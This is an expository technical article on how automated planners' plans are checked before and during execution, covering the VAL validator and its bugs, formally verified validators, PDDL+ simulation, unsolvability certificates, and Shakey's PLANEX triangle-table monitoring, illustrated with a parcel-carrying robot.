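# Plan validation and execution monitoring in automated planning and robotics

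## How planners, validators and execution monitors divide the work

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that choose actions in advance. A planner takes a description of the current situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that should achieve the goal. Planners have run on mobile robots and spacecraft, and in the video game *Killzone 2* a planner made new plans for the computer-controlled soldiers several times a second.

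Plan validation checks a finished plan before anyone uses it. Execution monitoring compares what happens while the plan runs with what the plan needs or predicts, and triggers replanning when the plan no longer works. Both exist because a plan is a prediction. The planner makes it from a domain model, a formal description of which actions exist, when each can be taken and what each changes. The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) points out that such a model will almost never match the robot's surroundings exactly, so a plan that reaches the goal in the model may still fail in practice.

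### A robot, a door and a parcel

Classical planning, the simplest variety, describes a state of the world as the set of facts that are true in it. Any fact missing from the set counts as false. This rule, called the closed-world assumption, saves the modeller from listing every false fact.

An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Write pre⁺(a) and pre⁻(a) for the facts that action a needs present and absent, and eff⁺(a) and eff⁻(a) for the facts it adds and deletes. In the notation of Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides, a is applicable in state s when pre⁺(a) ⊆ s and s ∩ pre⁻(a) = ∅, and the predicted next state is

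γ(s, a) = (s ∖ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a).

Everything an action does not mention stays the same. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It solves the problem if each action is applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce and the last state satisfies the goal.

A robot has to carry a parcel from room A to room B, and the door between them is closed. Its domain model has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
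|---|---|---|---|
| open(door) | robot in A, hand empty | door open | nothing |
| pick(parcel) | robot and parcel in the same room, hand empty | parcel in hand | hand empty, parcel in that room |
| go(A,B) | robot in A, door open | robot in B | robot in A |
| drop(parcel) | parcel in hand | parcel in the robot's room, hand empty | parcel in hand |

The initial state has three facts: the robot is in A, the parcel is in A, and the hand is empty. It includes no fact about the door, so under the closed-world assumption the door is closed. The goal is for the parcel to be in B. This way of writing actions goes back to STRIPS, the planner of the early robot Shakey. Its standard notation today is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which dates from about 1996.

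A planner can find the answer by predicting forwards. At the start, open and pick are applicable. If the planner tries pick first, the robot cannot open the door because its hand is full, and it cannot go because the door is closed. Only drop remains, and it leads back to the initial state, which the planner discards as a repetition. The planner then backs up and tries open. If it tries go next, the robot ends up in B with the parcel still in A, and the model has no action for going back. None of the four actions applies in that state, so it is a dead end, meaning that no sequence of actions leads from it to the goal. The other choice after open is pick, followed by go and drop, which leaves the parcel in B. The plan is therefore open, pick, go, drop. Ghallab and colleagues use nearly the same case, a robot that opens a door before it fetches a tray because it cannot open the door while holding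 the tray.

This problem has seven reachable states, few enough to check by hand, but the numbers rise quickly in larger problems. In a textbook example with two robots, three loading docks and three containers, the variables allow 1,019,215,872 combinations of values, but fewer than 750 of them make physical sense. In the worst case, search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem description. Practical planners therefore use heuristic functions (estimates of the remaining cost) and rules for discarding unpromising branches, all implemented in code that can have bugs.

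Classical planning also assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that the duration of actions doesn't need to be modeled. Most real environments break these assumptions. Nau considers the resulting errors acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. Many of the components around a planner exist to handle errors that are frequent or have severe consequences.

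### From planner to robot and back

The planner receives the domain model, the initial state and the goal, and returns a plan or reports failure. For the parcel, it returns the plan open, pick, go, drop.

That plan goes to a plan validator, along with the domain model and the problem. The validator reports whether the plan reaches the goal according to the model. It does not need to search. It starts from the three initial facts, tests the preconditions of open, applies the effects, moves on to pick, and at the end checks whether the parcel is in B. This takes four precondition tests, four updates and a comparison. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) gives this simplicity as the main reason to have a validator. A small program is easier to inspect than the planner and less likely to contain mistakes.

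The plan then goes to the executive, the program that turns plan steps into commands and tracks their completion. To carry out open(door), it has to make the robot approach the knob, identify the type of door, grasp the knob, turn it, and pull while backing away. The domain model contains none of these details, and the executive can handle some failures itself. For example, if the gripper slips on the knob, the robot may be able to reposition it and continue, but if the door is locked, the action fails and the robot needs a different plan.

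The execution monitor receives the model's predictions and the sensor readings, and returns either a signal to continue or a call for a new plan. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005), a survey of the field, divides this work into diagnosis and state evaluation. Diagnosis estimates the current state of the world and the events that led to it, since sensors usually reveal only part of that state. State evaluation checks whether the plan is still good in that state. Fritz considers this step crucial because, outside artificial examples, many discrepancies don't affect the plan. For example, if a colleague closes the door after the robot has carried the parcel through it, the observed state no longer matches the model's prediction that the door is open, but the plan still works because the only remaining action, drop, doesn't require an open door.

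Whether the monitor raises an alarm here depends on which check it runs, and the checks Nau lists vary widely in thoroughness. A monitor that compares the observed state with the state the last action should have produced will raise an alarm about the closed door, but one that predicts the remaining actions from the observed state and tests whether they still reach the goal will not. A more thorough monitor can run a physical simulation of the remaining steps, but the robot may have to wait for the result while the world keeps changing.

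Suppose the colleague shuts the door earlier, just after the robot has picked up the parcel. The next step, go, is no longer applicable. The monitor passes the current state to the planner as a new initial state: robot in A, parcel in hand, door closed. The planner returns drop, open, pick, go, drop. This plan is correct under the model, though it looks a little odd, because the robot has to put the parcel down to free its hand for the door.

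Making a new plan from the current state is called replanning. Plan repair changes the failing part of the old plan and keeps the rest. Here, repair could produce the same five actions by adding drop, open and pick before the remaining go and drop. There is more reason to repair a plan when it has already led to commitments or tied up resources.

Some systems skip the testing and replan after every action. This suits unpredictable surroundings but requires a fast planner. Replanning only when a test fails saves computation, but Ghallab and colleagues warn that the system may then detect a problem too late to fix it easily. In their example, somebody puts an extra object on the robot in a hallway. The current plan extends only to the next room and still works, so the robot carries the object there before it considers leaving it behind.

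### What a separate check can find

Validators and monitors are both separate from the planner, but which errors they can find depends on what they compare the plan with. This can be the planner's own model, a second, independently written description, or the world as measured by sensors.

Validating a plan against the planner's own model finds search bugs. Suppose a mistake in the search code makes the planner return pick, open, go, drop. A validator reaches the second step, finds that the hand is not empty, and rejects the plan. VAL, the validator used in most planning competitions, performs this kind of check.

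Suppose the search code is perfect, but the person who wrote the model forgot that the open action needs an empty hand. Under that model, pick, open, go, drop is a correct plan. The planner produces it and the validator accepts it because both use the same model, so running more validators with that model would not catch the error.

Even for search bugs, the verdict depends on how each program interprets the modelling language. Abdulaziz and Koller give the example of PDDL's "Either" construct, which lets an object have one of several types. It can be interpreted in more than one way, so two validators could disagree about the same plan even if neither has a programming error. Validators also become more complex when plans involve time. In Abdulaziz and Koller's lift example, the doors must stay closed for the whole ride, so a validator has to test conditions during an action as well as at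 its start. To address these problems, they defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and proved that their validator implements the definition. Such a proof removes doubts about the validator but does not correct errors in the planning model, such as the missing empty-hand condition in the parcel example.

A second description can expose the missing condition, unless its author also left it out. This description could be a physics-based simulation, which Ghallab and colleagues suggest for testing plans in more detail than is practical during the planner's search. If the simulation modelled the arm realistically, a gripper holding a parcel would fail to turn the knob. Another option is a test oracle, a program that checks plans against requirements written separately from the domain model.

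Such requirements can also cover matters that the goal leaves out. The parcel plan leaves the door open, and the model has no action for closing it. The open door is a side effect, since the goal neither includes it nor rules it out. A validator therefore has no reason to reject the plan, and a monitor has no reason to report an error because the open door matches the model's prediction. With a separate rule that doors must be closed at the end, the validator would flag the plan before the robot moved.

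Writing a second description takes more modelling and introduces its own mistakes. When the two descriptions disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Neither description can be complete, either. Fritz traces this to the qualification problem, which John McCarthy identified in 1977: it is impossible to state every condition under which an action has its intended effect. Opening a door, for example, requires an empty hand, a working hinge, an unlocked lock, no chair wedged under the handle on the far side, and countless other conditions.

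Observation can detect failures that nobody listed beforehand. If a chair is wedged against the door, for example, the door will still be closed after the open action. Only observation can detect surprises, such as the colleague at the door or a parcel slipping from the gripper, and it can also reveal model errors through their consequences. But the robot has to act before the monitor can observe the result. This delay matters little when a door fails to open, but it is serious when the action is irreversible. If the parcel slips out in room A and the monitor detects the loss only once the robot is in B, the robot is already in the dead end from the planner's search.

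Sensors also give wrong readings. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish the observed state, which represents the robot's knowledge and may be partly out of date, from the true state of the world. A wrong reading can cause a monitor to stop a sound plan or let a broken one continue.

Detecting an error also leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the parcel is too heavy for the gripper. After pick, the monitor detects an empty gripper and requests a new plan. The planner receives the same state and model, and returns pick again. Fritz describes how PLANEX, the program that monitored Shakey's plans, can loop endlessly in a similar way when the model includes an effect that an action never has.

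Whether the closed-world assumption causes harm depends on which fact is missing. If the door is open but not recorded as open, the planner only adds an unnecessary open action. If the parcel's location is not recorded, the parcel is in no room in the model, so the pick action never becomes applicable and the planner reports that no plan exists. Ghallab and colleagues describe a workaround: put a likely location into the initial state, send the robot to look, and replan with another guess if the object is not there.

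This works for facts that the model can express, but an open world also contains objects and events that the model does not list. If a dog lies down in the doorway, no fact in the parcel model changes. The door is still open and the robot is still in A with the parcel in its hand. The monitor can detect that the go action did not bring the robot to B, but it cannot report why, because the model has no fact for the reason. Given the same state and the same four actions, the planner returns the plan go, drop.

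## VAL and the planning competitions: checking a plan before it runs

The International Planning Competition runs different planners on the same problems and compares the plans they return. Its third edition, in 2002, used PDDL2.1, a new version of the planning language in which actions can take time and change numerical quantities. The entrants' planners produced more than 5,000 plans. In *Validating plans with continuous effects*, Howey and Long (2003) considered an automatic validator essential even just to evaluate the results. They developed VAL with Maria Fox for this purpose.

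The new language, PDDL2.1, also needed a shared interpretation. Drew McDermott, who proposed PDDL with the first competition's committee, had already written a simple validator, but it accepted only plans in which one action follows another. Researchers had no widely accepted definition of a correct plan for more complex cases. PDDL2.1 came with a formal definition, but Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, point out that few people read such definitions in detail and even fewer fully understand them. Developers could submit test plans to VAL and see which ones passed. This helped even when they had proved their planner correct, since such a proof covers only their own reading of the language. In practice, a correct plan in the competition was one that VAL accepted, so any error in VAL would affect every entrant.

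### From the first action to the goal

VAL reads a domain model, a problem and one or more plans. It first checks syntax and types, which rules out, for example, a plan in which the robot picks up a room. Domain models usually describe actions in general form, such as pick(x) for any object x, so VAL replaces the variables with the objects in the plan. It then works through the plan from the initial state, testing each action's preconditions and applying its effects.

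Let s₀ be the initial state and a₁, …, aₙ the actions of the plan. VAL computes sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for each step, where γ is the function that predicts the next state. The plan is executable if every action aᵢ is applicable in sᵢ₋₁. It is valid if it is executable and the last state, sₙ, satisfies the goal. For the parcel plan, the trace looks like this:

| Step | Preconditions tested | State afterwards |
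|---|---|---|
| start | none | robot in A, parcel in A, hand empty |
| open(door) | robot in A, hand empty | robot in A, parcel in A, hand empty, door open |
| pick(parcel) | robot and parcel in the same room, hand empty | robot in A, parcel in hand, door open |
| go(A,B) | robot in A, door open | robot in B, parcel in hand, door open |
| drop(parcel) | parcel in hand | robot in B, parcel in B, hand empty, door open |

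All the tests succeed and the last state has the parcel in B, so the plan is valid. A plan containing only open(door) would be executable but not valid, because it would leave the parcel in A.

The trace for the faulty order (`pick`, `open`, `go`, `drop`) stops at step 2 because `open` requires the fact "hand empty", which `pick` has removed.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that the plan failed. On request, it also names the failing action and advises how to change the state, which here would be to make "hand empty" true. If a precondition joins conditions with "and", VAL lists every false one, and the user has to fix them all. If it joins them with "or" and none holds, VAL lists the alternatives, and fixing one is enough. King's College London's web page for VAL gives the example of an action for reviewing a book. Either the reader must have the book and have it open, or the book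 must not be worth reading. If Bob has a closed book that is worth reading, VAL advises making the book open or making it not worth reading. VAL derives this advice only from the precondition's formula, so it doesn't include an action that would produce the missing fact, or the other changes that such an action would cause.

Checking a sequence of actions takes little computation, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan. Hierarchical plans can be harder to check. A hierarchical planner starts with a task such as "deliver the parcel" and splits it into smaller tasks by fixed rules until only actions remain, and a plan is correct only if the rules can produce it. A validator can check the splits one by one if the planner supplies them, but if it receives only the actions, it has to search for suitable splits itself. This search problem is NP-complete, so no known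 method solves every case quickly.

### Actions that take time

An action with a duration can have conditions at its start, conditions at its end, and invariants, which must hold throughout. VAL replaces each of these actions with two instantaneous ones, one for the start and one for the end, and sorts them all by time. Between neighbouring time points, it inserts a test of the invariants of all actions in progress. VAL can then check the resulting sequence in almost the same way as the parcel plan.

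Suppose go(A,B) takes 10 seconds and the door must stay open throughout. In the plan, one robot starts go(A,B) at second 10 and another robot closes the door at second 15. The door is open at second 10, so the start condition holds, and the invariant test between seconds 10 and 15 succeeds. The test between seconds 15 and 20 fails because the door is closed, so VAL rejects the plan.

If the second robot closes the door at exactly second 10, the result depends on which action comes first, and the plan doesn't settle that. PDDL2.1 therefore allows two actions at the same instant only if they don't interfere. Neither may change a fact that the other's preconditions mention, and neither may add a fact that the other deletes. In the form that Abdulaziz and Koller use, instantaneous actions a and b must satisfy

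facts(pre(a)) ∩ (eff⁺(b) ∪ eff⁻(b)) = ∅ and eff⁺(a) ∩ eff⁻(b) = ∅,

and the same with a and b exchanged. Closing the door changes the fact "door open", which the precondition of go mentions, so the two actions interfere and the plan is invalid.

By default, VAL treats actions less than 0.01 time units apart as simultaneous. The user can change this tolerance on the command line, but Abdulaziz and Koller note that too large a value makes VAL reject otherwise valid plans.

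Some facts change on a known schedule without any action by the robot, such as whether a shop is open if it opens at 8:00 and closes at 17:00. The modeller can list these changes in the problem file. VAL then adds actions to the plan that make the changes at the listed times, and checks the combined plan.

### What happens between the steps

ICAPS, the main conference series on automated planning, lists a plan validator among the resources of the 2002 competition. The validator came with the note "no continuous effects yet!", meaning it could check an action that added 25 litres of fuel at its end, but not one that added fuel gradually. Howey and Long later extended VAL to handle gradual change, and their main example shows why this was necessary.

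A generator has to run for 100 time units and burns one unit of fuel per time unit. Its tank holds 60 units and starts full. Two spare tanks with 25 units each can drain into it, one at a time, while it runs. The total of 110 units is enough, but the generator's tank must never overflow or run dry. A spare tank drains more slowly as it empties, so the flow from the first tank is 2 − 0.08t, where t is the time since refuelling began.

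Suppose the generator starts at time 1 and refuelling starts at time 6, when the generator holds 55 units. The fuel level is then

V(t) = 55 + t − 0.04t².

The first spare tank takes 25 time units to empty. The generator holds 55 units at both the start and end of this period, so a validator that tested only those two moments would find nothing wrong. Halfway through, however, the level reaches 61.25, which exceeds the generator's capacity of 60. VAL has to find when the level crosses 60 by solving 0.04t² − t + 5 = 0. The solutions are about 6.91 and 18.09, and the generator overflows between those times.

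More complicated conditions lead to harder equations. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, accept only methods that are certain to find every solution in the interval, because a missed solution could hide a violation. They use Sturm's theorem and Descartes' rule of signs, two classical results about the roots of polynomials. VAL could then guarantee a result only if all continuous effects were linear, or if they were polynomial and no invariant contained a polynomial of degree above two. Later versions covered more cases, including some exponential functions. For invariants that are still too complex, the user can tell VAL to assume they hold and continue. A verdict of "valid" then depends on those assumptions, which a person has to check.

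A planner could avoid the equations by treating all 25 units as arriving at once. It would then wait to refuel until time 26, when the generator has room for all of them. This is safe, but it excludes every plan that refuels earlier, and in a tighter problem the planner might report that no plan exists when there are many.

### Plans with little margin

Power on a spacecraft also changes gradually. Howey, Long and Fox applied VAL to Beagle 2, a Mars lander that charged its battery from solar panels and had to keep enough energy for heating at night. Its power margins were so narrow that modelling the charge in a few large steps would not have been accurate enough. The mission failed in December 2003, so the plans would never run. The European Space Agency funded the project to explore how planning software could help people plan a lander's operations. The project's domain model grew from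 just over 50 actions to nearly 70.

*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes a system in which people write plans, and VAL checks them and suggests repairs. In one example, a lander was to move its instrument arm close to a rock named "peanuts", take a picture, and begin a long series of microscope images 3,550 seconds into the plan. VAL found that the imaging action violated two invariants because the microscope was not in focus and the arm was not in position. The repair software proposed adding an action to find the focus and another movement of the arm. After these changes, one more precondition was still unmet. Howey, Long and Fox deliberately kept the software from repairing its own repairs so that the operator could accept, reject or change each round of suggestions.

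A valid plan can also be too fragile to use. In the generator example, Howey and Long give a plan that begins emptying the first spare tank at time 7.25, the earliest possible moment without the generator overflowing, and the second at 85.99, just 0.01 time units before the generator would run dry. VAL's standard check accepts this plan, although a tiny delay would make it fail. Howey and Long say that such a plan is not very robust and recommend refuelling well inside the permitted period.

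One way to measure this fragility is to shift the action times slightly and validate each altered plan. In 2006, VAL's developers studied how sensitive plans are to timing errors. Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues, in *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, instead vary the numbers in the initial state, such as the number of cars waiting at a junction. In each test, the plan either remains valid, is executable but misses the goal, or contains an action that is no longer applicable.

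The robustness of a plan can be defined as the probability that it is valid when the initial state varies in a realistic way. If all values of this probability are considered equally likely before testing, and the plan succeeds in S of N tests, the updated estimate follows a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1. For a plan that passes all of 100 tests, the 95% interval for robustness runs from about 0.97 to 1. The estimate depends on how well the sampled initial states represent those the plan will face. If they are drawn from historical data that contain no rush hour with a blocked lane, the estimate does not account for that situation.

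### Processes, events and the 2026 simulator PPS

In PDDL2.1, gradual change happens only while one of the plan's actions is causing it. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) describes PDDL+, an extension that adds processes and events. A process changes a quantity gradually for as long as its condition holds, and an event changes the state at once when its condition becomes true.

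VAL's web page uses a bath as an example. An action turns on the tap, which starts a process that raises the water level. If the water reaches the rim while the tap is running, a flood event makes the floor wet. Suppose the bath holds 100 litres, the tap delivers 10 litres a minute, and the plan turns the tap on at minute 0 and off at minute 12. PDDL+ plans list only actions, so the validator has to work out from the model that the flood happens at minute 10. If the goal is a full bath and a dry floor, the plan is invalid even though both of its actions are applicable.

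Events can also start new processes, which can trigger more events. In another version of the example, the plug comes out automatically when the water gets too high, and the bath starts to drain. Working out which events occur can take a lot of computation, since a large model may define as many as 10⁵² possible events to check at a single time point.

*PPS* (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) presents a simulator of the same name as a response to the shortage of tools for PDDL+. Unlike VAL, the simulator advances the clock in fixed steps, 1.0 long by default, and updates the processes and events at each step. This avoids solving equations for the exact moment a condition changes. But the simulator misses any event whose condition is true only between two steps, so the result can depend on the step length.

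PPS stops at the first action that is not applicable. In a sample run on a railway plan, it stopped at time 290. It then listed the unmet goals, including one that required a particular train to have stopped, and estimated how far the final state was from the goal. PPS can also print the complete state at every step, which helps modellers find mistakes in their processes and events. Each plan must include an end time because processes may continue after the last action.

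PPS uses the same software library as ENHSP, a planner for PDDL+. Scala and colleagues consider this an advantage because many people have already tested the library. But the shared code makes the check less independent, since an error in the part that reads the model could affect both programs in the same way.

### Errors in the validators

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018), Abdulaziz and Lammich compared VAL with their own validator and with INVAL, which Patrik Haslum had written in Common Lisp to keep the code close to the definition of PDDL. They ran all three on plans from the planner Fast Downward for problems in 27 competition domains.

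VAL crashed on 111 of the problems. These crashes are inconvenient, but they do not cause VAL to accept bad plans. In seven domains, VAL accepted fewer plans than the other two validators, and the differences add up to 111.

Using problems from outside the competitions, Abdulaziz and Lammich constructed incorrect plans that VAL reports as valid. The plans exploit an error in how VAL tests preconditions, which can make it confuse two different facts. If an action needs the fact (P OA OB), where P is a property and OA and OB are objects, VAL also accepts (P O AOB), a fact about the objects O and AOB. Both read POAOB without the spaces, which suggests that VAL joins the names together before comparing them. Suppose a warehouse has robots r and ra and rooms b and ab. If VAL made the same error there, a plan that needs robot ra in room b could pass because robot r is in room ab.

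VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action without preconditions. INVAL ran forever on models whose types formed a circle if its type checker was on. None of these three faults had shown up on the competition problems, so thousands of successful checks gave little evidence that the validators could handle the unusual names or models that a new application might contain. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all the bugs to the developers.

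They blame part of the problem on the many speed optimisations in VAL's C++ code, which make it hard to compare with the definition of PDDL. By their count, the code that decides whether a plan is valid takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL, while their own definition in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL takes 50. The counts are only roughly comparable because the tools support different features.

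### A validator with a proof

Abdulaziz and Lammich first defined a valid plan using sets and logical formulas. This definition could be short because it didn't have to run. They then wrote an executable checker and replaced the sets with efficient data structures, proving at each stage that the result stayed the same. Finally, they proved that the checker reports success if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Isabelle then generated the program code from the checker.

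The proof would be of little use if the definition were wrong, so they also proved several properties a sensible definition should have. For example, a plan whose actions all have arguments of the right types never produces a state with undeclared facts. They also showed that the definition agrees with an older account of planning actions by the logician Vladimir Lifschitz. People still have to judge whether these are the right properties to prove.

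Verified programs are often slow. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified program for checking software models that takes about 400 times as long as its unverified counterpart. Their validator does much better. The following table gives the longest time, in seconds, that each tool took to check a single plan in three domains where all the tools accepted the same number of plans.

| Domain | Plans accepted | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
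|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistics | 406 | 0.048 | 0.360 | 0.024 |
| rover | 70 | 0.088 | 0.856 | 0.116 |
| visitall | 70 | 0.528 | 50.992 | 1.304 |

Across all 27 domains, the verified validator never needed more than five seconds.

The proof doesn't cover the parser, which reads the PDDL files, or the command-line interface, which passes on the files and displays the result. If the parser misread an action, the verified code would check a different plan from the one in the file.

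The 2018 validator also had no support for actions with durations, which Abdulaziz and Koller added in 2022. Their version calculates with exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance for deciding whether two actions are simultaneous. In their tests on domains from the 2014 competition, it always agreed with VAL. It was consistently slower but never took more than a second. The parser was again not proved correct, and the validator did not support the gradual change in the generator example or the processes and events of PDDL+, although plans with these features are among the hardest to check by eye.

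A less demanding approach is to keep the validator short enough for people to read. *ArriVAL* (Asai, 2021) presents a 941-line validator for classical planning. Using two independently written validators also helps, since a disagreement between them points to a bug or an ambiguity in the language. VAL remains in use, although the version history on its web page ends in January 2011 and the page offers no warranty of reliability. *PDDLCoder* (2026), for example, uses it to find errors in planning models written by a language model.

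### When the planner finds no plan

A validator can check a plan because the plan contains everything needed to test it. If a planner reports that no plan exists, the validator has nothing to run through the model. The planner may be right, or a bug may have made it discard the search branch that contained a solution.

The planner can instead supply a certificate that the goal is unreachable. One kind describes a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no action can leave. Suppose the parcel model had no action for opening the door. The robot could only pick up the parcel and drop it, so the set would have two states, one with the parcel in room A and one with the parcel in the robot's hand. A checker can confirm that the initial state is in the set, that neither state has the parcel in room B, and that pick and drop only lead from one state to the other.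 These checks prove the certificate correct, and the checker doesn't have to repeat the planner's search.

In realistic problems, the set may be enormous and the certificate exponentially long. From 2017 onwards, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced certificates that work for many kinds of planner. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends the idea to claims that a plan is optimal, which an ordinary validator cannot confirm either. The planner writes its reasoning as a proof about linear inequalities, and an existing general-purpose proof checker verifies the core of the proof. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers problems in which actions take time.

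Certificates like these depend on the model, just as plans do. The two-state certificate is correct for a model without an open action, even if the real robot could push the door open.

### A valid plan and an escaped cat

Suppose a cat lives in room A. The robot carries out the actions open, pick, go and drop but leaves the door open, and the cat walks out. Both VAL and the formally verified validator accept this plan because the model doesn't include the cat.

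The modeller could add the cat in PDDL+, with an event that removes it from room A once the door has been open for a minute. If the plan takes two minutes, VAL can predict the escape. It still accepts the plan, because the goal is only to have the parcel in B. VAL rejects the plan only if the modeller also adds "cat in A" to the goal.

If the robot is faster and finishes in 40 seconds, the plan passes again, because VAL tests the goal at the end of the plan, when the cat is still in room A. To prevent the escape 20 seconds later, the modeller would have to add a closed door to the goal and give the robot an action for closing it.

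## Shakey's PLANEX: checking a plan while it runs

VAL tests a plan once, before anyone uses it. A robot may need a similar test after every step, because doors close and parcels slip while it works. PLANEX, the program that supervised the robot Shakey, was the earliest major treatment of this problem, according to *Report on State of the Art in Logic-Based Execution Monitoring* (Erdem, Eiter and Faber, 2004).

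The Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. The robot was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. It was called Shakey because the camera shook when the cart moved. It had no arm and moved boxes by pushing them. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team simplified the robot's surroundings. Half a dozen rooms held large blocks, painted so that a low-resolution camera could see their edges, and dark baseboards helped the robot correct its estimate of its own position. Even in these rooms, the state after an action often differed from the one the planner expected, as Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective*.

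### Why Shakey could not replan after every step

Shakey's planner, STRIPS, tries to prove the goal from the facts in its model. If the proof fails, it looks for an action that would add a missing fact, then tries to prove that action's preconditions in the same way. Once it can prove them, it applies the action to the model and returns to the goal. In the parcel example, "parcel in B" is missing and drop can supply it, so STRIPS next has to get the parcel into the robot's hand and the robot into B. STRIPS records the facts that each step relied on and passes this record to PLANEX with the plan.

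PLANEX runs the plan by calling prepared routines, which handle small problems themselves. The routine for going through a door checks a list of conditions in order, carries out the action for the first true one and starts again from the top. If Shakey is near an open door but badly placed, the routine lines the robot up. If the routine has no record of whether the door is open, it takes a picture. If the door is closed, it reports failure, and PLANEX then chooses what to do next.

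Replanning after every step would have removed many of these decisions, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) considered it too slow. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* reports that STRIPS, on their computer, needed about three minutes for a four-step plan and 14 minutes for a seven-step plan, including the time to prepare the plan for PLANEX. PLANEX was meant to skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and call STRIPS only when neither would help.

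### The triangle table

To do this, PLANEX needs a record of why each step is in the plan. Fikes and his colleagues stored this information in a triangle table, which has a column and a row for each step, plus a leftmost column for facts from the initial state and a bottom row for the goal. Each fact the plan relies on appears in the column of its source and the row of the step or goal that needs it. The full table also lists effects that no later step uses, so that STRIPS can reuse parts of the plan in other problems. The following version for the parcel plan leaves out those effects.

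| Needed by | From the initial state | From open | From pick | From go | From drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | robot in A, hand empty | | | | |
| pick | robot in A, parcel in A, hand empty | | | | |
| go | robot in A | door open | | | |
| drop | | | parcel in hand | robot in B | |
| goal | | | | | parcel in B |

The row for Drop includes "robot in B" because Drop leaves the parcel in whatever room the robot is in, and the goal is to have the parcel in room B.

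Suppose the robot is about to carry out the go action. The rows for open and pick no longer matter because those steps are over. The go and drop actions will supply the facts in their own columns. The other facts in the remaining rows, which come from the initial state, open or pick, must be true now. These facts are robot in A, door open and parcel in hand, and together they are called a kernel. If all of them are true and the remaining actions work as described, the rest of the plan will reach the goal.

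### Five kernels, from the goal backwards

The kernels can also be computed without the table. Let g be a set of facts that must hold after action a. If a deletes none of them, the facts that must hold before a are

R(g, a) = (g ∖ eff⁺(a)) ∪ pre⁺(a).

Regressing g through an action means removing from g the facts that the action supplies and adding the facts that it needs. If the action deletes a fact in g, g cannot hold right after the action, whatever state came before it. Fritz points out that a kernel is exactly the regression of the goal through the remaining steps, although Fikes and his colleagues did not describe it that way.

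The kernel after the last step is the goal, K₅ = {parcel in B}. Regressing it through drop replaces "parcel in B" with "parcel in hand" and "robot in B", which gives K₄. Go supplies "robot in B" and requires the robot in A and the door open, so K₃ contains those two facts and "parcel in hand". Pick supplies "parcel in hand" and requires the parcel in A and an empty hand. Open supplies "door open" and adds no new conditions.

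| Kernel | Facts | What PLANEX does if this is the highest true kernel |
|---|---|---|
| K₅ | parcel in B | stop |
| K₄ | parcel in hand, robot in B | run drop |
| K₃ | parcel in hand, robot in A, door open | run go |
| K₂ | parcel in A, hand empty, robot in A, door open | run pick |
| K₁ | parcel in A, hand empty, robot in A | run open |

K₁ is the initial state, as it should be for a correct plan. VAL also finds the plan correct, by simulating it forwards from a single starting state. The kernels cover every state from which some remaining part of the plan works, and the monitor only has to compute them once. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, compares them to the assertions that Robert Floyd attached to points in a computer program to prove it correct.

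After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first until it finds a true one, then runs the corresponding step. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS. Testing a fact requires calling a theorem prover, which can be slow, so PLANEX avoids testing the same fact twice. For example, if "parcel in hand" is false, that test rules out both K₄ and K₃.

### Three surprises

While the robot is opening the door, a colleague carries the parcel to room B. PLANEX finds that K₅ is true and stops. A simpler monitor that tested only the kernel for the next step would find that the parcel was not in A and start several minutes of planning, although the job was already done. Testing the kernels from last to first also avoids the unnecessary open action from the first section, where the model had no record that the door was open. If the robot notices the open door before it starts, K₂ is true and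 PLANEX begins with pick.

In the second surprise, described in the first section, the door shuts just after the pick. K₅ and K₄ fail because neither the parcel nor the robot is in B. K₃ and K₂ need an open door, and K₁ needs an empty hand. No kernel is true, so PLANEX has to replan. In Fikes's design, it gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, since one or two extra steps are often enough to get back to the old plan. Here, a single drop makes K₁ true again, and PLANEX can restart the old plan. If the door had shut before the pick, K₁ would already have been true, and PLANEX would have opened the door again without calling STRIPS.

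In the third surprise, the model also includes the fact "plant upright", which describes a potted plant in room A. The robot knocks the plant over while pulling the door open. The observed state no longer matches the prediction, but all four facts in K₂ are true, so PLANEX runs pick and the robot delivers the parcel.

### What PLANEX did on the real robot

Fikes traced a longer example on paper. Shakey has to push three boxes together, but its model has three errors: one box is in the wrong place, another is missing, and a closed door is listed as open. The robot bumps into the missing box, adds it to the model and retries the step. It then finds that the misplaced box is already next to its neighbour, so PLANEX skips the step that would have pushed them together. At the closed door no kernel is true, and STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors. The robot fetches the third box that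 way, and PLANEX returns to the original plan for the final push.

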